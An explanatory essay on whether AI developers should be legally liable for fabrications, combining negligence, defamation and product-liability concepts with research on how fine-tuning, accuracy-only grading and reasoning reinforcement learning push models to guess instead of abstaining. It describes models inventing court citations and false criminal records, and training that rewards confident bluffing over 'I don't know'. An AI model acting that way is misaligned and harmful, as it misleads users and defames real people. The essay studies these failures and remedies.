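# Should AI developers be liable for fabrications caused by how they train their models?

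## What a fabrication is, how models are trained, and what liability means

A large language model is a computer program that generates text from statistical patterns in a very large body of writing. Companies use these models to run chatbots, search assistants and research tools. Some of the text is false. Models have given lawyers decisions that no court issued, given scientists articles that nobody wrote, and attributed crimes to real people who committed none. Researchers usually call this output "hallucination", but "fabrication" is plainer and does not suggest that the program perceives anything.

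The company that trains a model chooses the training text, the example answers and the scoring, and some of those choices make the model fabricate more often. Deciding whether the company should pay for the resulting harm requires terms from engineering and from tort law, the branch of law under which injured people sue for compensation.

### Fabrications and other falsehoods

A fabrication is a false statement of fact that a model produces without support in its sources or its training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each answer was in the right form and gave no sign of being a guess.

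Researchers disagree about whether a fabrication has to be false. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) counts any claim that the training data do not support, even a true one. Courts require falsity, since a true statement is not defamatory, however the model produced it. The lack of support also matters, because a false claim that came from a source suggests an error by whoever wrote the source rather than by the developer who trained the model.

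Suppose a customer asks a chatbot about a private contractor by name, and the chatbot answers that the contractor was convicted of fraud. The answer is a fabrication because no such conviction exists and nothing in the training data or the customer's question suggests one. Small changes to these facts would mean the answer was not a fabrication.

If a local newspaper had once printed the accusation by mistake, and the developer had trained the model on that newspaper, the model would have copied an error. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for hallucination, does not count such errors as hallucinations. Its example is a model with training data up to September 2023 that gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris games that answer is wrong, but it matches the model's training data. A copied accusation can still be defamatory, since repeating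 someone else's libel is not ordinarily a defence. But the complaint would then concern the text the developer collected, and a change in fine-tuning might be irrelevant to it. Distinguishing a copied error from a fabrication requires searching the training data, which usually only the developer can do.

A distorted summary misstates a real document. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives the example of a news article reporting that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed analysts' expectations, which a model summarizes as exceeding them. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes a summary that turns the approval of an Ebola vaccine into a rejection. Researchers call these errors "intrinsic" hallucinations, meaning output that contradicts the material given to the model, and use "extrinsic" for output that lacks support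 in the training data. Anyone who has the original document can check the summary against it, but the contractor's customer has no document to check.

Users sometimes ask for falsehoods. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, distinguish creativity, which is deliberate, from hallucination, which neither the designer nor the user intends, though they acknowledge a gray area between the two. A customer who asks for a short story in which the contractor goes to prison knows that the story is untrue. If the customer then posts it online as news, the customer is the one deceiving readers.

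### How common fabrications are

The best-known count of fabrications comes from court cases. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, covers matters in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. It omits fabrications that nobody noticed. It describes the landmark case, *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm for a filing that cited at least six non-existent decisions. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

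*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the database held 2,203 court matters in October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. Not all of these matters involve only fabrications. In 933 of them, a party cited a real authority for something it does not support, which is closer to the distorted summary. One filing can contain both faults, as the one in *Mata* did. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

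The total keeps rising, but new cases seem to be slowing. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 2,334 cases as of late November, with 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The fourth-quarter count will grow, since more than five weeks of the quarter remained. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and he does not think the overall number is high.

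The evidence conflicts on whether newer models invent fewer references. Demir cites work on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall. But a Stanford re-test of twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 found that the newest almost never invent references, according to a Russian press account by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Differences between models may explain much of the conflict. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that the share of accurate references ranged from 10.2% for the worst model to 98.4% for the best. A fabrication rate, the share of answers to a stated set of questions that contain a fabrication, therefore means little unless it is reported with the model and the questions.

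Fabrications are far more numerous outside the courts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers against bibliographic databases. Some references failed to match even before chatbots existed, because of typing errors and obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the excess over that earlier rate. They estimated that four collections of papers contained 146,932 invented citations for 2025, assuming the trend up to August held to the end of the year. About 85% of the invented citations in a sample of biology preprints survived into the published journal version.

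Citations dominate these statistics because it is easy to check whether a reference exists. A false remark about a private person, in a conversation that only one customer reads, leaves no comparable evidence.

### Where the developer chooses

Developers train a model in stages. A training choice is a decision the developer makes at any stage about data, reward or grading that affects how the model behaves.

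In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next fragment, or token, from those before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process for a model whose makers released all of its data and code. That model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. The developer decides which sources to include, which duplicates to remove and which documents to repeat. No selection can prevent all false statements, since Kalai and colleagues proved that even error-free text would yield a model that makes some. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a base model completing a sentence about the American president in 2006 with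 George W. Bush's name, then continuing into internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

Supervised fine-tuning turns a pretrained model into something like an assistant. The developer assembles example questions with the answers the model should give, and trains the model to produce similar answers. Lambert describes this stage as mostly teaching format and the basics of following instructions. People or another model may write the examples. The developer also decides whether any of the example answers are "I don't know", and whether the examples contain facts that were absent from pretraining. Including such facts measurably affects fabrication.

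Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its answers and strengthening whatever behaviour scored well. When it uses human preferences, people called raters compare answers and pick the better one. The developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict their picks, then uses it to score the main model's answers in bulk. The developer also recruits the raters, writes their instructions and decides how hard to push the model towards high scores. Lambert warns that the reward is at best a proxy for what the developer wants. A rater who has never heard of the contractor cannot check a claim about a conviction, and may well prefer the answer that sounds more confident.

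When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, the developer doesn't need people to judge it. Developers make reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, mainly through reinforcement learning on such checkable answers. The developer chooses the questions, the checking program and the score for abstaining, which means saying "I don't know" or refusing to answer instead of guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a model with a one-in-ten chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues observe that most of the field's standard tests score answers this way.

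Training the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days. The stages after pretraining and its extensions took only about nine of those days, and the team ran each of these stages several times with different settings. A developer that works this way accumulates rejected versions of its model and their test scores. Commercial developers rarely publish these versions, but their files may already contain the comparison a court would want.

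### The contractor case in numbers

The chatbot in the invented case is a reasoning model. It fabricated in 10 of every 1,000 answers to questions about private people before its last fine-tuning, and in 25 of every 1,000 afterwards. With another training recipe, it would have fabricated in 12 of every 1,000 and said "I don't know" to a further 6% of questions.

Before the last fine-tuning, the step now in dispute, the model produced 10 fabrications per 1,000 answers. Afterward it produced 25, an increase of 15. The other recipe would have prevented 13 of those 25, but it would also have left 60 people in every 1,000 without an answer, some of whom would otherwise have got a correct one. No one can tell from the sentence about the contractor alone whether it belongs with the original 10 fabrications or the additional 15.

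### The legal terms

Liability means being legally responsible for harm, which usually requires paying money. Under fault liability, the defendant pays only if it behaved worse than the law requires. Under strict liability, it pays for harm that its product or activity caused, however careful it was. In the contractor case, a pure strict rule would treat all 25 fabrications alike, whereas a fault rule would focus on the ones that a better choice would have prevented.

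Developers can say, with some support, that no amount of care will bring the rate of fabrication to zero. Cossio gives a proof that every language model makes errors. It goes through the successive states of a model and constructs a set of right answers that differs from the model's output in each state. The proof is sound but helps a defendant less than it seems to, because it recognises only one correct output for every question, so "I don't know" ordinarily counts as an error too. Kalai and colleagues, who do not treat abstention as an error, note that a program that always abstains makes no errors. Such a program would be useless, but the proof does not show that a model must name a crime when a customer asks about a stranger.

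Negligence is the usual form of fault. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of the standard of care (the conduct the law expects of a reasonable developer), and thereby caused harm. Civil courts generally require the probability of causation (the chance that the harm would not have happened without the conduct at issue) to be more than 50%.

Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, made to at least one other person, such as a customer, that damages the subject's reputation. American law also requires fault. A private person such as the contractor must usually prove at least negligence, while a public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It is contested whose knowledge counts when a program composed the statement.

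Product liability holds makers and sellers responsible for defective goods. A design defect is a flaw in the product's design, so every copy has it. Many American courts require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, one that was feasible at the time and would have reduced the harm without unacceptable drawbacks. The contractor would propose the recipe with 12 fabrications in 1,000, and the developer would point to the 60 unanswered questions as a drawback. Lawyers often class design-defect liability as strict liability, though a test that weighs drawbacks against harm closely resembles negligence.

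A successful plaintiff may obtain damages (money, here for lost work and lost reputation), an injunction (a court order to do something or to stop), or both. To comply with an injunction, the developer would have to filter answers that mention the contractor's name or retrain the model, because the model generates each answer anew and there is no stored sentence to delete.

The defendant may be the developer, which trains or fine-tunes the model, or the deployer, which offers it to users, depending on what each did. A home-repair website that rents a model and offers it under its own brand is a deployer. It controls the standing instructions, the warnings and any connection to a search engine. If the website fine-tunes the model itself, it also becomes a developer, at least for that change. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. In *Mata*, though, the penalty fell on the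 lawyers who had filed ChatGPT's fabrications.

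## Which training choices make models fabricate more

In the contractor case, the last fine-tuning raised the fabrication rate from 10 to 25 per 1,000 answers by assumption. In a real dispute, someone would have to prove that it did. The best proof is a controlled experiment: researchers train copies of a model that differ in one training choice and compare the results. Comparisons of models that companies have already released are weaker evidence, because those models differ in many ways. Researchers can use theory to explain why a choice should matter, but usually not to estimate how much.

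Four training choices may make models fabricate more: fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model, grading that gives no credit for "I don't know", reinforcement learning for reasoning, and training on human preferences. All four are applied after pretraining, when the model already fabricates.

### What pretraining leaves behind

Kalai and colleagues derived a lower limit on a base model's error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The limit is roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This relies on Alan Turing's estimate that the share of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. For a birthday missing from the text, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong,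 because those appear many times.

A private contractor probably appears in the training text once or not at all, so questions about him are among the hardest for a model to answer correctly. But the lower limit on fabrication applies only to a model whose probabilities match its training text. Pretraining pushes a model towards that match, and later training can undo it by making the model abstain. The limit therefore explains why a base model fabricates, but it doesn't set a minimum rate of fabrication for the finished chatbot.

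Pretraining may also explain some errors about facts that the model can reproduce. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote short biographies that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models from four developers to pick the right person. Error rates on the 2,925 questions ran from 2.50% to 37.23%, depending on the model and its settings. Models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the decisive fact alone. The researchers think the training text mentions some associations so often that they override the details of the question. A chatbot that confused the contractor with a better-documented person would be making this sort of error. However, all the tested models had already been fine-tuned, so fine-tuning may also have contributed.

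### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning often include facts that the base model cannot reproduce. Researchers had long suspected that training on such answers teaches a model to make statements it has no basis for. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this experimentally.

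The researchers used the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To find out which answers the model could already produce, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. If none of these answers was right, they labelled the fact "unknown", as they did for about 36% of the questions. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and trained a copy of the model on each.

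Long training on facts the model didn't know made it much less accurate. After 50 passes through a training set made up only of unknown facts, a copy of the model answered 25.8% of the test questions correctly. A copy trained just as long on facts the model sometimes got right scored 43.2%. The copy trained on unknown facts also got worse at questions the base model had consistently answered correctly, scoring only 55.8% on them.

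A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce during fine-tuning, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is known facts and half is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, falling to 36.4% once it has learned the unknown half too.

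The timing matters because models learn known facts much faster than unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues found that the unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped when performance on a separate set of questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data. With training stopped at that point, removing the unknown facts beforehand made little difference. The harm therefore comes from including unknown facts and continuing to train until the model has absorbed them.

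In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on three openly available models and looked for the mechanism. They trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts the models had reliably gotten right before. In the smallest model, accuracy on those facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 96%, so fine-tuning in itself did not cause the drop.

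Researchers considered three explanations for why learning new facts made a model less accurate about old ones. The model might have learned to answer regardless of what it had stored, it might have run out of room, or the new facts might have interfered with similar old ones. To test these explanations, the researchers taught the model facts about made-up places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes for names. Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while learning a million facts about places with codes for names lowered it by at most 4. A general habit of answering or a shortage of room should have done similar damage in both cases, so the result suggests that the new facts interfered with similar old ones.

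The loss also grew with similarity. A model represents each name as a long list of numbers, and researchers can measure similarity by how closely two lists align. With 10,000 new facts, the loss rose from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 as the average similarity to real cities rose from 0.45 to 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that pairs each name with an answer. Teaching it one new fact changes the scores of the possible answers for an old name by

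learning rate × strength of the push towards the new answer × overlap between the two names

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan slightly towards Greece. A random code gives an equally strong push, but it overlaps so little with Milan that little of the push reaches Milan. Many small pushes can add up until "Greece" overtakes "Italy". The account predicts which facts are more at risk, but not exact rates.

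Ordinary training data produced a smaller effect. The team fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers in which facts appear only incidentally. The model's factual accuracy ended at 79.5%, 7.4 points below the best level any of their training methods reached but only 2.6 points below the base model. Two alternative methods avoided most of the loss.

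These results help the contractor less than they might seem to, because Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got the same question right before fine-tuning. The base model probably never had a right answer about the contractor, so he would need evidence that the training made the model more likely to answer questions about people it had not learned about. That is the habit explanation. The test with random codes counts against it, but that test measured the loss of known facts, and a model could keep all of those while becoming less likely to say "I don't know" about other people.

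### Grading that gives nothing for "I don't know"

When a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering becomes

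p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold. An answer with probability p of being right then scores better on average than abstaining only if p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) is positive. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75%, and 9 at 90%. ("Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points.

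Results OpenAI published in 2025 show how much the scoring rule matters. Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three rows below apply different penalties to the published percentages.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| No specific answer | 1 | 52 |
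| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini scores two percentage points higher on accuracy alone, despite giving nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining, which favours o4-mini. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its instructions than a passable answer that contains a fabrication.

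A test can influence training only indirectly, in two ways. A developer may use the scores to decide which version to release, or may use the same scoring rule as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the release decision. The researchers had GPT-5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. Their scores imply that wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of questions. Right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a developer that selected on accuracy would have rejected the safer version.

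That is evidence about incentives, not about what any developer did. Under the theory, much of the fault also lies with the tests the whole field uses rather than with one company's decisions, and three of its four authors were at OpenAI when they developed it. Still, a developer that sets its own rewards does not have to copy those tests.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards only a correct final answer, so the arithmetic above applies directly. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four openly available models of up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, but all the problems had answers,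 so that reply never earned a point.

The researchers then tested the models on questions with no answer, such as word problems with a missing number. All four models abstained less than before. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 8% of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%. In the worst cases the abstention rate fell by more than 80%, though most of the models had not abstained often to begin with.

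The team then repeated the training but replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also abstained on 99% of a set of unanswerable general questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% after the standard training. The change carried over to other subjects even though the training data contained only mathematics. One small mathematics model barely improved at 10% and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems.

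This experiment is the closest to the contractor's complaint because it tests whether a model answers when it should abstain. But nobody can answer a question about where all aliens live, whereas a question about a man's criminal record has an answer that the model lacks.

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared six pairs of released models on three hallucination tests and found sharply higher rates in the reasoning models. Only two of the pairs, DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B, compare an ordinary model with one trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. In the other four, the reasoning model had learned by imitating R1's written-out reasoning. In one of the tests, models judge which of two given answers is correct instead of writing their own. The comparison therefore covers several kinds of training and error.

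Li and Ng also offer three theoretical reasons why rewarding only correct final answers should cause fabrication. One is that it makes training unstable. A model that solves a problem with probability p gets a useful signal only in that fraction of attempts. When p is small, the signal's variance is large relative to the square of its average. That ratio is (1 − p)/p, which is 1 when p is 50% and 99 when p is 1%. Li and Ng instead call the variance itself extremely high when p is small, although they put it in proportion to p(1 − p), which shrinks as p approaches zero. Their point about instability still holds, but unstable training doesn't necessarily cause fabrication in particular.

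Exploration during training may also make models fabricate more, because a model has to keep producing varied answers to find rare correct ones, and many of those answers will be unsupported. However, this is hard to reconcile with *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that cites several studies in which reinforcement learning made a model's answers less varied.

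The last reason is that training can get stuck. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, every attempt scores zero, so training has no better attempt to reinforce and the wrong answer stays. This explains why a fabrication might survive reinforcement learning, but not why fabrications would become more common. None of the three arguments involves abstention, which the experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests is central.

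Rewarding only the final answer can also reinforce unfounded reasoning. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on geometry problems after replacing every diagram with a blank image. The model had to invent what the diagrams showed, and some inventions led to correct answers and were rewarded. Its accuracy on normal problems still rose. The experiment measured accuracy rather than fabrication, but it shows that this kind of reward does not distinguish sound reasoning from invention that happens to produce the right answer. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for unsupported steps and got fewer hallucinations with no loss of correct answers.

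However, *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that models generally hallucinate less after both supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning and then reinforcement learning. Fabrication increased when developers skipped the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, or only trained the model to imitate another model's reasoning. In their survey, Hu and colleagues contrast this finding with Li and Ng's and treat the question as open for models that receive the full training. They also report that growing evidence suggests reasoning models hallucinate more overall.

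Some of the conflict may come from the word "full". DeepSeek-R1 had supervised preparation, yet Li and Ng found it worse than DeepSeek-V3. Two of the four models that Shi and colleagues trained had already had ordinary instruction tuning, and their abstention rates fell too. Preparation alone does not seem to prevent the problem. How training rewards abstaining may matter more, and that can't be determined from a label such as "full pipeline". GPT-5-thinking-mini, a reasoning model, declined to answer about half of the SimpleQA questions.

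### Training on human preferences

There is much less evidence on training with human preferences, and it is mixed. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human preferences, or on another model's preferences, reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Shi and colleagues, however, suggest that preference data may contain too few refusals or fail to reward them. They did not test this explanation.

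Both could be right, because raters can only reward what they can recognise. Many raters know that a popular conspiracy theory is false, or can quickly find out, so their choices would train the model not to repeat it. When they cannot check a claim, such as the one about the contractor's conviction, they may favour the more confident answer. If so, preference training could reduce well-known falsehoods while increasing invented details about private people, and an overall fabrication rate would not show the difference.

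To test whether preference training causes more fabrication when raters can't check the answers, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same questions, with only one copy rated by people able to check its answers. They would then count fabrications about well-known and obscure subjects separately. Without such a test, a plaintiff who blames preference training has a plausible mechanism but little evidence that it caused the fabrication.

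### Published rates since 2025

Developers' own figures are a large part of why people suspect that reasoning models fabricate more. In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a system card, or safety report, that included hallucination rates on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The rate was 16% for the older reasoning model o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. OpenAI attributed o3's higher rate to the model making more claims overall, both correct and false. All three are reasoning models, so the figures do not isolate the effect of reasoning training, but they show that a newer model from the same developer can hallucinate much more often on questions about people.

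Later models reversed some of that rise. Kalai and colleagues (2026) say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models. They also ran SimpleQA on four leading reasoning models of late 2025, and their published scores imply the following rates.

| Share of SimpleQA questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% | 44% | 7% |
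| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave wrong answers about equally often, for different reasons. Gemini answered almost every question and was usually right. Claude got about half as many right but abstained on a third of the questions. The researchers used default settings and warn that this was not a controlled comparison between models.

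Such figures are easy to misread, as a later set of results shows. The website Live in the Future listed 2026 hallucination rates from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. It also listed GPT-5.5 as answering 57% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis counts wrong answers as a share of the questions that a model did not get right, so GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of all questions. That is about 0.65 false answers for every correct one. The website instead divided 86 by 57 and concluded that the ratio was about 1.5.

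These models are no longer the newest, and the figures cannot show which training choice caused the differences between them. The percentages are far above the contractor's 25 in 1,000 because test designers choose hard questions, so a developer's published rate on such a test is a poor measure of how often its chatbot fabricates in everyday use.

### How strong the evidence is

Of the training choices that may increase fabrication, fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts has the strongest evidence. Controlled experiments on several models show that it makes them lose facts they had already learned, and that leaving out the unfamiliar facts prevents the loss. Gekhman is an author of both main papers, so the confirmation is not fully independent. The effect also depends on long training, and the finding concerns facts the models had already learned, rather than people unfamiliar to them.

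Another controlled experiment, using small models and unanswerable questions, tested reinforcement learning that never rewards "I don't know". It measured the behaviour at issue in the contractor case. The evidence for large commercial models comes mostly from comparing released models, and those comparisons conflict. A plaintiff would do better to point to how the developer scored abstention during training than to blame reasoning training in general.

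The claim that accuracy-based tests encourage fabrication is theoretical, though comparisons of released models give it some support. Guessing certainly scores better on these tests, on average, than declining to answer, but how much the tests shaped a particular model depends on how its developer used the scores. Training on human preferences ranks last because whether it increases or reduces fabrications about private people is unknown.

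## What the developer could have done instead, and at what cost

Even if a training choice made a model fabricate more, a negligence or design-defect claim usually fails unless the developer had a safer choice. In the hypothetical contractor case, another training recipe would have produced 12 fabrications per 1,000 answers instead of 25, but left 60 more questions unanswered. A real plaintiff would have to find such a recipe in published research or in the developer's files, show that it was usable when the developer trained the model, and estimate what users would have lost with it.

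### What abstaining costs

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. Per 100 questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini gave 49 fewer wrong answers than o4-mini and only two fewer right ones. It answered 48 of every 100 questions and still got 54% of those wrong, while o4-mini answered 99 and got 76% wrong.

GPT-5-thinking-mini was slightly less accurate because it abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly. Kalai and colleagues reported in 2026 that it became the more accurate of the two models when the question stated how wrong answers and abstentions would be scored. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the training change responsible. But it does show that by September 2025 a leading developer had released a model that abstained on half of a hard test.

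How much a model loses by abstaining depends on the questions. On SimpleQA, most of o4-mini's guesses were wrong, and by declining to guess, GPT-5-thinking-mini gave up only about one right answer for every 25 errors it avoided. The contractor's chatbot fabricates in only 25 of 1,000 answers, so at most 13 of the other recipe's 60 extra abstentions can replace fabrications. At least 47 replace answers that contained none, which means the recipe gives up at least 3.6 sound answers for each fabrication it prevents. It is worth adopting only if a fabrication does at least 3.6 times as much harm as a sound answer does good. An invented fraud conviction probably does that much harm, but a wrong guess at someone's job title may not.

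### Rewards for abstaining and for honest confidence

The simplest change to reinforcement learning is to add questions for which only "I don't know" earns the point. Shi and colleagues did this with a tenth of their mathematics problems, and one of their models then abstained on most unanswerable questions.

A developer can also deduct points for wrong answers, as exam boards have long done. Kalai and colleagues cite Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples. They propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can abstain unless a guess is harmless. In their 2026 test, four leading models abstained more when the instructions set a higher threshold. But instructions alone did not make the models cautious enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them.

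Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence instead of abstaining. Beside each answer the model gave a number q between 0 and 1, and the reward was

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with full confidence earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses 1. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right averages 0.01 points if it reports 10% confidence and −0.8 if it reports certainty. Because p² grows with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

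The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions, with some of the background paragraphs for the questions removed. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of answers it got right. Ordinary reinforcement learning left a gap of 0.37, and the new reward reduced it to 0.03. Accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. The average response grew from 92 tokens to 249 because the model wrote out an analysis of its uncertainty. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, responses averaged 113 tokens and the gap was 0.09. On six other sets of questions, the new reward left a gap of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training.

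These figures don't measure how often the model fabricates. The model still writes the sentence about the contractor, and a customer may remember the conviction and forget the "10% confident" beside it. To prevent that, the developer or deployer would have to withhold answers below some level of confidence, which works only if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. After ordinary training, when one right and one wrong answer were paired at random, the right one had the higher confidence only half the time, no better than chance. With the new reward, it did so in 68% of pairs on the other sets of questions. A cut-off based on these confidence levels would stop some fabrications, but it would also withhold many right answers and let some confident errors through.

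### Checking each step of the reasoning

Li and Ng proposed an algorithm, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), to remedy the fabrications they attributed to rewarding only the final answer. FSPO splits the model's written reasoning into sentences, and a second program compares each sentence with supplied evidence, such as Wikipedia passages. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average sentence score, plus one point if the final answer is correct. FSPO also adjusts the training signal for individual sentences, so the model becomes less likely to produce a contradicted sentence even when the final answer was right, and more likely to produce a supported one even when the final answer was wrong.

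Li and Ng trained three small models on 2,000 questions with evidence and 8,000 mathematics problems. The best results came from Qwen2.5-7B-Base.

| Test | Before training | After FSPO |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: truthful answers | 38.2% | 58.4% |
| HalluQA: truthful answers | 39.5% | 52.0% |
| HaluEval: picks the true answer of two | 48.0% | 83.0% |
| GSM8K: correct mathematics answers | 65.2% | 89.5% |

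The "before" column describes a model with no fine-tuning, so any reinforcement learning would have produced part of the gain. When Li and Ng compared FSPO with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data, FSPO did better on both HaluEval and a mathematics test. About 42% of the FSPO-trained model's TruthfulQA answers were still untruthful.

The burden on users would be small, since responses were about as long as after ordinary training. The developer would have to collect evidence for the questions and run the checking program on every sentence of eight answers to each question. Adding more factual questions did not keep helping. When the researchers used 8,000 instead of 2,000, mathematics accuracy fell and the results on HaluEval were mediocre.

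FSPO as published penalises sentences that contradict the evidence, but there is rarely a document stating that a private person has no criminal record. If the evidence never mentions the contractor, a sentence about his conviction scores 0, the same as a filler word such as "Wait". A developer could penalise unsupported claims instead, as Gui and colleagues did in 2026 with FaithRL, but would need a checker that can tell a factual claim from filler.

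### Fine-tuning without damaging old facts

If the dispute is about supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, the developer could most easily have stopped training early or left those facts out. Either way, the model would have learned few of the new facts, and teaching them may have been the purpose of the fine-tuning.

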